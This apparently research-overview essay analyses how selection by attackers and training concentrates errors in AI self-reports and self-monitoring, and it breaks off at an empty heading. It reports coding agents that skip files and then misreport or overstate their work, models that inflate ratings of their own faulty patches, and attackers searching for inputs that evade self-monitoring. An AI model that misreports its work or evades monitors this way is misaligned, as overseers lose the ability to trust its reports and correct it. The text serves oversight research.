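# How optimization pressure selects the cases where AI self-reports fail

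## What a model's self-report is, and the argument that it fails where it is needed

A large language model is a program that produces text. Companies also let such models write code, read email and operate computers, often for long stretches with nobody watching. No one can read everything a model does, so developers want easy ways to check on it. One of the easiest is to ask the model whether it would refuse a request, whether it opened all the files, or whether the patch it just wrote is safe to merge. Its answer is a self-report, which is a model's own statement about its behaviour, reasons, confidence or internal state. Developers practise self-monitoring when they use self-reports to detect or stop a model's bad behaviour. More broadly, a monitor is anything that scores a model's behaviour for oversight, such as a second model that reads the first one's work.

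Self-reports are often right, but an overseer may not see a representative sample of them. An attacker tries many inputs and keeps those that work, and training similarly reinforces behaviours that score well. If either process tends to select cases where the self-report is mistaken, the overseer will see far more mistakes than they would expect from a test on everyday inputs.

### Four kinds of self-report

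The easiest kind of self-report to check is a model's prediction of its own behaviour, because a researcher can compare the prediction with what the model does. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, ranging from harmless questions to plainly harmful ones, and then gave them the same requests in fresh conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 88.9% of the time. The check still involves some judgement because models often refuse in part. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy for the Claude and GPT models changed by 15 to 32 points.

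A model's account of its past actions can be checked against a log. Coding agents, which open files and run commands by themselves, usually finish with a written summary of what they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review jobs and compared the summaries with the transcripts. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as looking at a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent gave a misleading summary, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap. The prompts did not pressure the agents to hide anything.

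Action logs are a limited check on self-reports, though. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 5,115 agent sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions executed. Some omission is inevitable when a session runs to dozens of actions. A bigger problem is that 32.0% of the claims were about outcomes, such as all tests passing, which an action log is poorly suited to confirm. Agents also seem to make the most errors about outcomes. Of the 339 claims coded in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% overstated the success of the task. Agents make simpler errors too, as when one reported fourteen pending to-do items but the directory held ten.

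By contrast, no single outcome can refute a stated confidence. A model that gives itself an 80% chance of being right and then turns out wrong may still have chosen the correct number. Checking its confidence requires many answers, and about 80% of those it rated 80% likely to be right should be right. Gondil collected a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each refusal prediction.

Finally, a model can give a verdict on its own output, for example by rating the risk of an action it has just taken. This verdict can be checked against an independent fact about the output, such as whether code passes its tests. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and computer actions. The models rated an item as safer and more correct when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier work than when the user presented the identical item in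 a new conversation. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed malicious instructions planted in the code base. Telling a model that it had written the item did not by itself have this effect. The bias was strongest when the model had actually just produced the item it was rating.

### How researchers count the errors

Take refusal prediction, with "will refuse" as the positive answer. A false positive is a predicted refusal followed by compliance, and a false negative is predicted compliance followed by a refusal. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that come out right, hides the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 made 60 false positives and 3 false negatives in Gondil's test. Gondil calls these predictions conservative, which is fair as a description of how the model rates harm. An overseer who had relied on them would have expected sixty refusals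 and got sixty answers. (In most other monitoring work "positive" means "this is bad", and the dangerous error is then the false negative.)

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates two things that accuracy runs together: how well an observer tells cases apart, and how readily the observer says yes. The measure of the former is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

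d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of actual compliances that it predicted would be refusals. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The criterion, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], measures the model's lean towards yes or no and is negative for a model that over-predicts refusal. A model with 95% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of about 3.3 and no lean. One with 99.4% hits and 22% false alarms has nearly the same d′, but its criterion is close to −0.86. Gondil reports a similar d′ and criterion for Llama 3.1 405B, whose accuracy was only 80.0%, so a model can have high sensitivity and still make many wrong predictions.

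Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how well stated confidence matches accuracy. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its actual accuracy, weighting each group by its size. On this measure, where zero is perfect, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.017, GPT-5.2 scored 0.095 and Llama scored 0.216. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence level, so sending only unsure cases to a human would have missed most of them.

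Verdicts often come as scores, which researchers evaluate using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good item gets a better score than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the study by Khullar and colleagues, AUROC fell from 0.99 when models rated patches presented afresh to 0.89 when they rated a patch in the same reply that produced it. The drop came mostly from faulty patches, whose ratings rose more than those of correct ones.

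All of these numbers describe performance over whatever inputs the tester picked, and all of them can change when the mix of inputs changes.

### What is known about introspection in language models

Whether to trust a self-report outside the test set depends partly on where the report comes from. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access using the example of hunger. A person knows she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outsider with the same data and computation lacks. A model without privileged access might still describe itself correctly by guessing from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

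The best-known evidence that models can have such access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The study trained one model to predict facts about its own answers, such as whether the output would be an even number or favour the short-term option, and trained another model on the same facts about the first. If both had only the training data to go on, neither should have had an edge. But Llama 3 70B predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it, with a 17% advantage in accuracy, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Before training, the models did only about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training, they still struggled to predict long outputs, such as stories, and the skill did not carry over to related tasks.

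In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activations (the numbers passing between a network's layers) for a concept. He added that pattern to a model's activations while it read an unrelated prompt, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, noticing and naming the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and injection strength. Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell if it meant what it said. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked about it, and the model said the word was an accident. When he injected the activation pattern for "bread" beforehand, the model accepted the word as intended. The model's answer therefore depended on an internal state that an experimenter could fake.

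Lindsey sets four criteria for a genuine introspective report. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report inside the network rather than through text the model can reread. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own, which Lindsey concedes he has not shown directly. He writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

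Sceptics have mostly tried to show that apparent introspection needs no inside information. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared the probabilities that 21 open models assign to sentences with the models' answers when asked which sentence is better English. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict. They matched the probabilities of a near-identical model, differing only in its random starting point, about as well. Models can also sometimes correctly name their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. But experiments by Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, indicate that they infer it from the style of the text they have just produced, which any reader could do.

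Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined tasks in which models predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. The researchers then repeated Lindsey's injection test on open models, adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but its activations were unchanged. The two models that best reproduced Lindsey's result also called these trials injections. The models still could not tell the two apart when given a separate answer for prompt manipulation, which suggests that they detect only that something is odd. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reach the compatible view that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying what it was about.

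Even a correct report of an internal change may be weak evidence of wider self-knowledge. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed the activations of the open model OLMo 3 32B on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They compared its answers with those of a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activations. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The disturbance was easy to detect even before the model could report it, so a model need not gain any general ability to inspect its own workings to learn to report it.

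These results conflict less than they seem to, because Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task and Song and colleagues did not. However, the benchmark study *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models without special training, though performance did not transfer straightforwardly across tasks or models. A recent overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the overall evidence mixed.

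*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is probably the most informative study for oversight, because it tests behaviours an overseer cares about. Across nine evaluations, including flattery, reward hacking and lying under pressure, it compared what models said they would do with what they did. When models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was +0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to +0.24, but the same model did about as well, at +0.28, when asked about "capable AI agents in general". Frontier models of 2026 were no better. On this evidence, a self-report is mostly a flattering theory of how a typical assistant behaves, so it will be least accurate where a model behaves differently from the typical assistant.

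### The argument in three premises

No single publication seems to state the whole argument. It has to be assembled from work on introspection and calibration, on attacks, and on what training does to a model under a monitor. Set out in order, it runs:

1. Errors in self-reports are concentrated in some inputs. Call the set of inputs on which a given report is wrong its failure region.
2. Attackers, red-teamers (people who look for a model's failures on its developer's behalf) and training all reward finding those inputs.
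3. The cases that oversight exists to catch come largely from such searches.

The conclusion is that error rates on ordinary inputs understate the errors that oversight will meet.

A line of arithmetic makes the claim exact. Let e(x) be the chance that the self-report is wrong on input x. Let w(x) be how many times more common x is among the cases oversight meets than among ordinary inputs, so that w averages 1 over ordinary inputs. Then

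error rate met by oversight = ordinary error rate + Cov(w, e)

where the covariance runs over ordinary inputs. If selection, meaning any process that makes some inputs or behaviours more likely because of how they score, favours cases where the report is wrong, the covariance is positive and the conclusion follows. If selection pays no regard to whether the report is wrong, the covariance is zero and the ordinary test was fair. The formula covers only inputs with some chance of turning up in ordinary use. About strings that never would, an ordinary test gives no information.

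The first premise has decent support. Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour with 98.8% accuracy on requests it almost always answers, but with 77.8% accuracy on requests it refuses 20% to 40% of the time. Khullar and colleagues likewise found inflated verdicts mainly on bad code.

The second premise needs a link between misbehaviour and false self-reports. An attacker wants misbehaviour and has no interest in the self-report itself. If the model freely admitted what it had done, oversight would easily catch the cases the attacker found. One link arises whenever overseers use self-reports to detect misbehaviour, because attempts that the model reports fail, and those that survive are the ones it didn't report. Training may create another. Smyth and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever a grader scores highly, can favour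 apparent success over honesty about incomplete work.

The third premise is the most open to objection. Agents in the same study misreported their work on ordinary jobs, under neutral prompts and with no attacker. The study's benchmark measures how often agents overclaim but doesn't test where the habit came from, so it can't confirm that training was the search that found overclaiming, though that may well be true. Khullar and colleagues come closest to the conclusion, in a special case. Developers usually test monitors on fixed examples, which makes a self-monitor look better than it is when it judges its own fresh output in use. This gap also arises without an adversary.

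### Three ways for a self-report to fail

The argument speaks of errors in general, but they differ in kind, and a search may treat them differently.

A boundary failure happens because the case lies close to the line between two verdicts. The refusal boundary, for instance, is the range of requests over which a model goes from usually complying to usually refusing. A small change of wording there can flip the behaviour, which makes it hard to predict. Philosophers have a principle for this, the margin for error, on which someone knows something only if it also holds in cases too similar for them to tell apart from the actual one.

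A blind spot is a group of inputs that are far from any such line and on which the report is consistently wrong. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would abandon a correct answer in each subject when a user pushed back. It answered 0% every time. Its actual rate varied by subject, and this variation correlated with the average behaviour of other models at +0.37. Closeness to a line does not explain why the model answered 0% for every subject. Across their evaluations, models understated their rates of harmful behaviour by 0.19 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.42 on PropensityBench, a test of misuse.

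The remaining kind concerns how a report arises, and such a report may be correct for a long time. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call it causal bypassing when a model accurately describes an internal state but that state plays no part in causing the description. They compare this to a person who correctly says he is using a mental shortcut, but only because he has read that people generally use it. They expect such reports to fail in unfamiliar contexts, since no training can supply stored self-knowledge about every situation.

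Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found the effect after ordinary training on correct answers. They trained models to report the activation of a single neuron, and when the neuron was left unchanged, the reports closely tracked its true values. When they overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports for many neurons, especially those in later layers, no longer tracked it. The models had learned to rely on some cue in the text that usually accompanies the neuron's activation. When the researchers included overwritten values in training, the reports tracked the neuron much better and were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

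A bypassing report can therefore pass every test on ordinary inputs and become unreliable as soon as something separates the cue from the state. The same problem may affect confession training, in which developers reward a model for admitting misconduct, because the admissions may be accurate in training and still depend on a cue.

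## Why self-reports are least reliable near a decision boundary

Boundary failure has the most developed theory of any way a self-report can fail. Philosophers have long asked whether people can always tell what they feel or believe, and according to one influential argument, they can't when the state is about to end. That argument is about knowledge, but an overseer mostly cares how often a report is wrong. Connecting the argument to error rates requires a simple statistical model, and then some data on what language models do near the refusal boundary.

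### The argument from slowly warming up

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is also in a position to know that they are in it. He argues that almost no condition is luminous. This includes feeling cold, even though it is hard to see how someone could feel cold and be unable to tell.

Imagine a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She attends to the question all morning, so whenever she is in a position to know that she feels cold, she does know it. Now divide the morning into milliseconds. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument as four claims that cannot all be true:

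1. If she feels cold at one moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold. (This is luminosity.)
2. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. (This is the margin for error.)
3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. She does not feel cold at noon.

She feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity she knows it, and so by the margin for error she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating these two steps implies that she still feels cold at noon. But the story stipulates that she feels cold at dawn and doesn't at noon, so either luminosity or the margin premise must be false. Williamson rejects luminosity, and concludes that at some point in the morning she feels cold but isn't in a position to know it.

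Critics mostly accept the story and attack the margin premise. *Luminous Margins* (Weatherson 2004) retells the story almost unchanged, with a Mr Davis warming up as the afternoon sun heats his apartment. The premise looks like a step in the paradox of the heap, which assumes that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. If a millisecond could never make the difference between feeling cold and not feeling cold, a person who felt cold would never stop feeling cold.

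Srinivasan defends the premise by deriving it from more modest claims. The main one is a safety condition, which says that a person knows something only if they don't falsely believe it in any very similar situation. For example, if a prankster has put a screen showing rain outside someone's window, that person doesn't know from looking out that it is raining, even if it is. Srinivasan adds an empirical claim that when people believe something in one situation, they are disposed to believe it in very similar ones. Someone who thinks that a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles will tend to think the same of a jar of 999. Without this second claim, the woman might stop believing that she feels cold in the very millisecond that she stops feeling it, and her belief would be safe. With it, her belief in her last millisecond of feeling cold is true but isn't knowledge, because she could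 easily have held the same belief a moment later, when it would have been false.

Some critics reply that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are too closely linked for this argument to work. If the feeling and the belief necessarily stop together in anyone who is paying attention, there is no nearby false belief. Srinivasan answers with a stricter condition, on which high confidence in a nearby falsehood also rules out knowledge, even when that confidence falls short of belief. In her example, Mirra looks at a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. She believes something only if she is at least 70% confident of it, and she is 70% confident that the front row is made up of barns and 69% confident that the back row is. All her beliefs are true, but it would be odd to say she knows that the front row is made up of barns.

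This part of the defence is easier to resist. Selim Berker objects that someone whose confidence fades exactly in step with the feeling is as reliable as anyone could be. Srinivasan replies by imagining a man whose confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals how full it is. When the glass is a fifth full, he is 20% confident, which is poor judgement because the glass is obviously less than half full. The conclusion may not depend on this dispute, however. In *Anti-Luminosity*, Ramachandran (2009) rejects Williamson's argument but still concludes, by another route, that people do not always know whether they feel cold.

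Srinivasan concedes that the argument would not apply to a creature whose confidence dropped abruptly at the exact point where the feeling ended. She claims only that people are not like that. Whether language models are like that is also an empirical question. If a model gives similar self-reports on similar requests while its behaviour changes somewhere among them, it has the same problem as the woman. Abrupt changes in its reports would help only if they occurred where its behaviour changed.

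De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that the reasoning does not carry over to what people believe about their own beliefs. He begins with a related argument of Williamson's about Mr Magoo, who is looking at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. Williamson assumes that whenever Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it. He also assumes that Magoo knows his eyesight is too poor to rule out a height one inch less than the true one. Magoo knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall, and from this he can deduce that it is not 2 inches tall, then not 3, and so on up to 666. But nobody can know a falsehood, so Williamson rejects the first assumption. De Rizzo allows that this argument may work for knowledge. If "believes" replaces "knows" throughout, however, Magoo ends up with a false belief, which is not a contradiction.

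The warming-up argument needs a different reply. When it is applied to belief, the question is whether the woman always knows that she *believes* she feels cold. Srinivasan's defence then requires her confidence about her own belief to fade gradually as well. De Rizzo doubts that it does. On several accounts of self-knowledge, people find out whether they believe something by considering the thing itself, without inspecting their own minds. Confidence in "I believe this" might then jump from zero to certainty when the belief forms. Or it might exactly match the confidence in the belief itself. In that case, there would be no imprecise discrimination for a margin to guard against. De Rizzo admits that the empirical support for either picture is indirect.

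His way around the problem depends on people forming a report from the state it describes. A model could do something similar if it predicted whether it would refuse by starting to work out its answer. But a refusal is a future event, so even a perfect report of which way the model is leaning now would not show how chance will affect the outcome.

Williamson's conclusion, if it holds, also doesn't establish how accurate self-reports are near a boundary. The woman's belief that she is cold is true in the last millisecond that she is cold, and a model's prediction about whether it will refuse may also be true close to the refusal boundary. The argument implies only that such a prediction could too easily have been wrong to count as knowledge. Estimating how many of these predictions will be wrong requires assumptions about probability.

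### A threshold with noise

Suppose each request has a score, s, for how strongly it pushes the model towards refusing. The model refuses when s plus random noise is greater than zero, and the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of a refusal is then 50% at s = 0, 84% at s = 1, and 98% at s = 2.

The best a reporter that knew s perfectly could do is predict a refusal whenever s is positive. It would be right 50% of the time at s = 0, 84% at s = 1 and 98% at s = 2. It makes mistakes because the behaviour is partly random, not because its self-knowledge is flawed.

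Now give the report noise of its own, of the same size and independent of the noise in the behaviour. If the chance of a refusal is p, the report also predicts a refusal with probability p, and the two agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This comes to 50% at s = 0, 73% at s = 1 and 96% at s = 2. The cost of faulty self-knowledge is the gap between the two reporters. For p of at least one half, the gap is

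(2p − 1)(1 − p)

which is zero on the line itself, peaks at 12.5 percentage points where the model refuses 75% of the time, and shrinks again further out. Exactly on the boundary, then, better knowledge of s would not improve the predictions at all. The gains from better self-knowledge lie a little to either side.

Fleming and Daw's *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (2017) describes a richer model of this kind for people. One noisy signal drives a person's choice, another drives their confidence in it, and the two signals may share some of their noise. In this model, people judge their own choices with the same kind of computation they use to judge other people's. Shared noise can make a self-report more accurate than chance even at the boundary. If the noise in the report and the noise in the behaviour had a correlation of 0.5, the two would agree 67% of the time at s = 0.

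A model predicting its behaviour in advance cannot foresee all the accidents that decide a borderline case. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For each of 1,946 requests, the researchers generated five separate chains and then sampled five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain varied much less, on average, than answers to the same request across different chains. For each model, there were also some requests where the chain almost entirely determined whether it refused or complied. On those requests, the outcome depends on chance differences that arise during the reasoning, so a model can't take them into account when it makes a prediction beforehand in another conversation. A model that describes its behaviour afterwards, with the reasoning in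 view, doesn't have this problem.

The threshold model can also represent bias in the report. Suppose the report predicts a refusal whenever s plus its own noise exceeds −2, instead of zero. At s = −1, the model complies 84% of the time but predicts a refusal 84% of the time, so its predictions are right only 27% of the time. Moving the report's threshold back to zero would remove this bias, but no choice of threshold would raise the 50% accuracy at s = 0.

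### Four models predict their own refusals

Gondil's refusal study is the most direct test of these ideas. Its 300 requests covered ten topics, including weapons, fraud and hate speech, at five levels of harm. Each request had two paraphrases, which made 900 trials for most models. The model predicted whether it would refuse each request and rated how harmful the request was, and an automated classifier labelled its eventual reply. The main analysis counts partial refusals as refusals.

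All four models told the two outcomes apart well overall. Their d′, the measure of sensitivity, was 3.51 for Claude Sonnet 4, 3.29 for Llama 3.1 405B, 3.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.40 for GPT-5.2. Gondil then grouped the requests by how often each model had actually refused them across the different wordings. Accuracy in each band was as follows:

| How often the model refused | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 405B |
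|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

Every model did worst in the middle bands. GPT-5.2 had 75 requests in these bands, a quarter of the total, and the accuracy figures imply that they produced between 70 and 76 of its 100 errors. The Claude models had only 32 to 38 such requests each, which is a large part of why they scored higher overall.

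Errors peaked on requests labelled "likely harmful", where Sonnet 4 mispredicted 20.7% of trials, compared with 9.0% for requests labelled "borderline". Gondil calls this surprising, but it is roughly what the threshold model predicts. The "borderline" label describes the request, not the AI's chance of refusing it. The refusal rate was 57% for the likely harmful requests and 0.3% for the borderline ones, so the boundary between answering and refusing fell within the likely harmful group.

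A refusal rate of 57% across a group of requests doesn't mean that each one was a toss-up, because the model may have always refused some and always answered the rest. Gondil takes the 57% as a sign of "genuine behavioral uncertainty", but also reports that hardly any single request was truly ambiguous. If so, many of the likely harmful requests were not close calls.

Accuracy also varied by topic. Gondil describes weapons as the hardest topic for every model, at 85.6% to 91.9%, although GPT-5.2 scored lower on hate speech (82.2%) and fraud (84.4%). The Claude models were almost perfect on hate speech. Gondil argues that models predict themselves well where their training drew clear rules, and that questions about weapons often have legitimate uses in history or chemistry. Alternatively, some topics may contain more requests near the boundary, in which case the differences would reflect the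 models' behaviour more than their knowledge of it.

GPT-5.2 shows a clearer fault in its confidence. A model that is about equally likely to refuse or comply can still report accurately by saying it is unsure. People do roughly this when they sort things into categories. In *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence* (Boldt, de Gardelle and Yeung, 2017), participants judged the average colour of an array and were more confident the further that average lay from the boundary between the two answers. When they said they were certainly correct, they were wrong only 3.0% of the time.

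GPT-5.2 gave 87.0% of its predictions the top confidence rating, and most of its errors were among them. It was right 89.8% of the time at top confidence and about 83% of the time otherwise, so its ratings were a weak guide to whether a prediction was right. Only about 117 predictions had less than top confidence, while about 225 were for boundary requests. Even if all 117 had been for boundary requests, nearly half of the boundary predictions would still have had top confidence. Randomness in the model's behaviour can explain wrong predictions on these requests, but a model that accounted for that randomness would have given them lower confidence.

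Sonnet 4.5 did much better. It was right 98.3% of the time at top confidence and about 80% of the time otherwise. Sending the 15% of its predictions that were below top confidence to a human would have caught roughly two-thirds of its errors.

### What three wordings can show

Gondil also concludes more broadly that models' behaviour is "rarely truly ambiguous", because each model had at most one request that it refused between 40% and 60% of the time. But each request had only three wordings, an original and two paraphrases. With one reply to each wording, the only possible refusal rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, none of which falls between 40% and 60%. If a model had a 50% chance of refusing each wording, its measured refusal rate would be 33% or 67% three times in four, and 0% or 100% the rest of the time.

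The trial counts mostly support this reading. Three of the models have 900 trials each, exactly three per request. Llama has 1,070 because it received additional variants, so some of its requests could have had other rates. These figures add up to 3,770, but the paper reports 3,754 and doesn't explain the difference. The single ambiguous request, a question about explosives put to Sonnet 4.5, had an accuracy of exactly 50%, which is impossible with three trials, so it must have had a different number. Still, for at least three of the four models, the scarcity of ambiguous requests follows from the design and isn't evidence about how the models behave.

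Small samples also blur the bands in the other direction. A request that a model refuses only 10% of the time has a 24% chance of producing exactly one refusal in three tries, which would put it in the 20–40% band. The middle bands therefore probably contain some fairly clear cases where the model happened to depart from its usual response once.

The three-trial design also gives a better baseline for the middle bands than the near-perfect scores at the extremes. If a model refuses one wording in three, predicting compliance every time is right 67% of the time. Predicting refusal every time is equally accurate for requests that it refuses two times in three. A reporter that knows only which way the model leans on each request would therefore score 67%. GPT-5.2's scores of 66.0% and 69.1% are close to that, so its drop in accuracy near the boundary can be explained without a failure of self-knowledge.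 In the threshold model, a report with equal and independent noise would have scored about 56%.

The Claude models scored 75% to 79% in the same bands. Making the same prediction for every wording of a request can score at most 67%, so the models' predictions must have varied with the wording, and in the right direction more often than not. This is consistent with shared noise, in which some quirk of the wording affects both the prediction and the reply. But the gain is only about eight to thirteen correct predictions per model, so the evidence is tentative, though worth following up.

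The fall in d′ near the boundary is hard to interpret. Gondil reports that GPT-5.2's d′ dropped by 71%, from 1.78 on requests it reliably answers to 0.51 on those it usually answers. But with three trials per request, a refusal rate below 20% means no refusals, which leaves the hit rate and d′ undefined. Gondil applies a standard correction that adds half a count to the hits and one to the number of refusals. This sets the hit rate to one half, whose z-score is zero. The 1.78 therefore comes entirely from the model's few false alarms and does not measure how well GPT-5.2 tells refusals from compliances. The accuracy figures are a better measure of how much worse it does near the boundary.

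*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) comes closer to settling how common ambiguous cases are, because it used more trials per request. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models and collected twenty replies per prompt from each model, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, about 75% of the prompts got the same label all twenty times. Larsen puts 7.9% of prompts in the most unstable range, where the most common label covered 40% to 60% of the replies. Most of these were requests for copyrighted text. When he merged the labels into two, about 5% of prompts had less than 80% agreement.

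So Gondil's conclusion may be roughly right, even though his own data could not have shown it. Larsen's evidence is also limited, because his models have only 7 to 12 billion parameters and he tested no harmless requests, which leaves out half of the range. Some of the instability also comes from the labelling. When one model gave five identical replies to a prompt, the labelling model still gave them inconsistent labels 5.8% of the time.

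Larsen's results do fit the threshold model in another respect. As he raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the average share of prompts with mixed labels rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. More noise widens the refusal boundary, so the same model can respond unpredictably to more requests at a higher temperature.

Researchers can also estimate the probability of refusal without counting replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse too much, adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed list of refusal phrases. This gives a continuous number for each request, close to p in the threshold model. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it misses refusals phrased in other ways. With a model that reasons before answering, researchers would also have to average over many chains of reasoning.

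### Errors away from the line

Not all the errors in Gondil's study were boundary failures. Llama wrongly predicted a refusal on nearly a third of the trials in its lowest band, which contains requests it reliably answers. Only 18 of its requests fell in the middle bands, so these can account for roughly a tenth of its errors. Almost all the others were on requests where its behaviour was steady. This is the misplaced threshold described earlier, and it shows up in Llama's strongly negative criterion.

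Llama has few boundary cases, seemingly because its behaviour was consistent. Its predictions were biased towards refusal, and Gondil suggests that this explains the small number of boundary cases. It can't, because the bands depend on what a model did, not on what it predicted.

Sonnet 4 shows a milder version of the same pattern. It made no errors on requests it reliably refuses and at most 28 of its 63 errors in the middle bands, so more than half of its errors were on requests it answered every time. Gondil's explanation is that models identify a request as harmful and predict that they will refuse it, but answer more of these requests than they predict. A model's harm rating was the best single predictor of its errors, although the correlation was only 0.27.

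An overseer can correct for a consistent bias after comparing enough predictions with behaviour, so it matters which kind of error dominates. The model's confidence may not help find this bias. Llama was right 76.3% of the time when it gave its top confidence rating, and about 94% of the time when it did not.

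## How searching multiplies a small error rate

If an AI's self-reports are wrong on one in a thousand ordinary inputs, they can still be wrong on half the inputs an overseer sees when those inputs come from someone looking for errors.

### The selection formula

Let e be the share of ordinary inputs on which a self-report is wrong. Suppose that some process makes each failing input k times as likely to turn up as an input on which the report is right. The failing inputs then have a combined weight of ek, against 1 − e for the rest, so their share of what turns up is

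ek / (1 − e + ek)

If e is 0.1%, the share is 1% for k = 10, 9% for k = 100, 50% for k = 1,000 and 91% for k = 10,000. The odds of a failure start at 1 to 999, and selection multiplies them by k, which is Bayes' rule in odds form. The share reaches half with much less selection when the report is less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mispredicted 4.3% of its responses in Gondil's test, and at that error rate a k of about 22 would be enough.

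The formula is the simplest case of the covariance formula given earlier, with the same extra weight on every failing input. It doesn't determine how large k is in practice, but some selection methods limit it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) summarises Taylor's proof of one such limit. A quantilizer ranks actions by score and picks one at random from, say, the top 10% of some ordinary distribution of actions, whereas a maximizer picks the best one. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of acting at random from the ordinary distribution, because no action can become more than 10 times as likely. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. The same reasoning applies to wrong self-reports, so picking from the top 1% could raise an error rate of 0.1% to at most 10%.

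The formula applies to any kind of error, not only missed misbehaviour. An auditor who keeps rewording a question until a model confesses is selecting for false confessions as well as true ones. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes a similar point about evidence in general in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, which raises the concern that enough optimization pressure might make any model look misaligned.

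### Repeated tries

The crudest search is to try ordinary inputs one after another until a report comes out wrong. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each try fails independently with probability e = 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. The first failure takes 1/e tries on average, or 1,000 in this case.

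A developer who runs 1,000 ordinary tests on this report has a 37% chance of seeing no errors, and needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even if the developer sees none, attackers who then make 5,000 tries between them will almost certainly find one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company for which one at-fault accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is safe enough.

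The chance of finding an error depends a lot on whether the tries are independent. Suppose the report has a 0.1% error rate because it is always wrong on one topic in a thousand and always right on the others. Someone who makes 1,000 tries on a single topic will probably find no errors, because the report is probably right on that topic, but someone who tries a new topic each time is much more likely to find one.

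### Feedback and clustered failures

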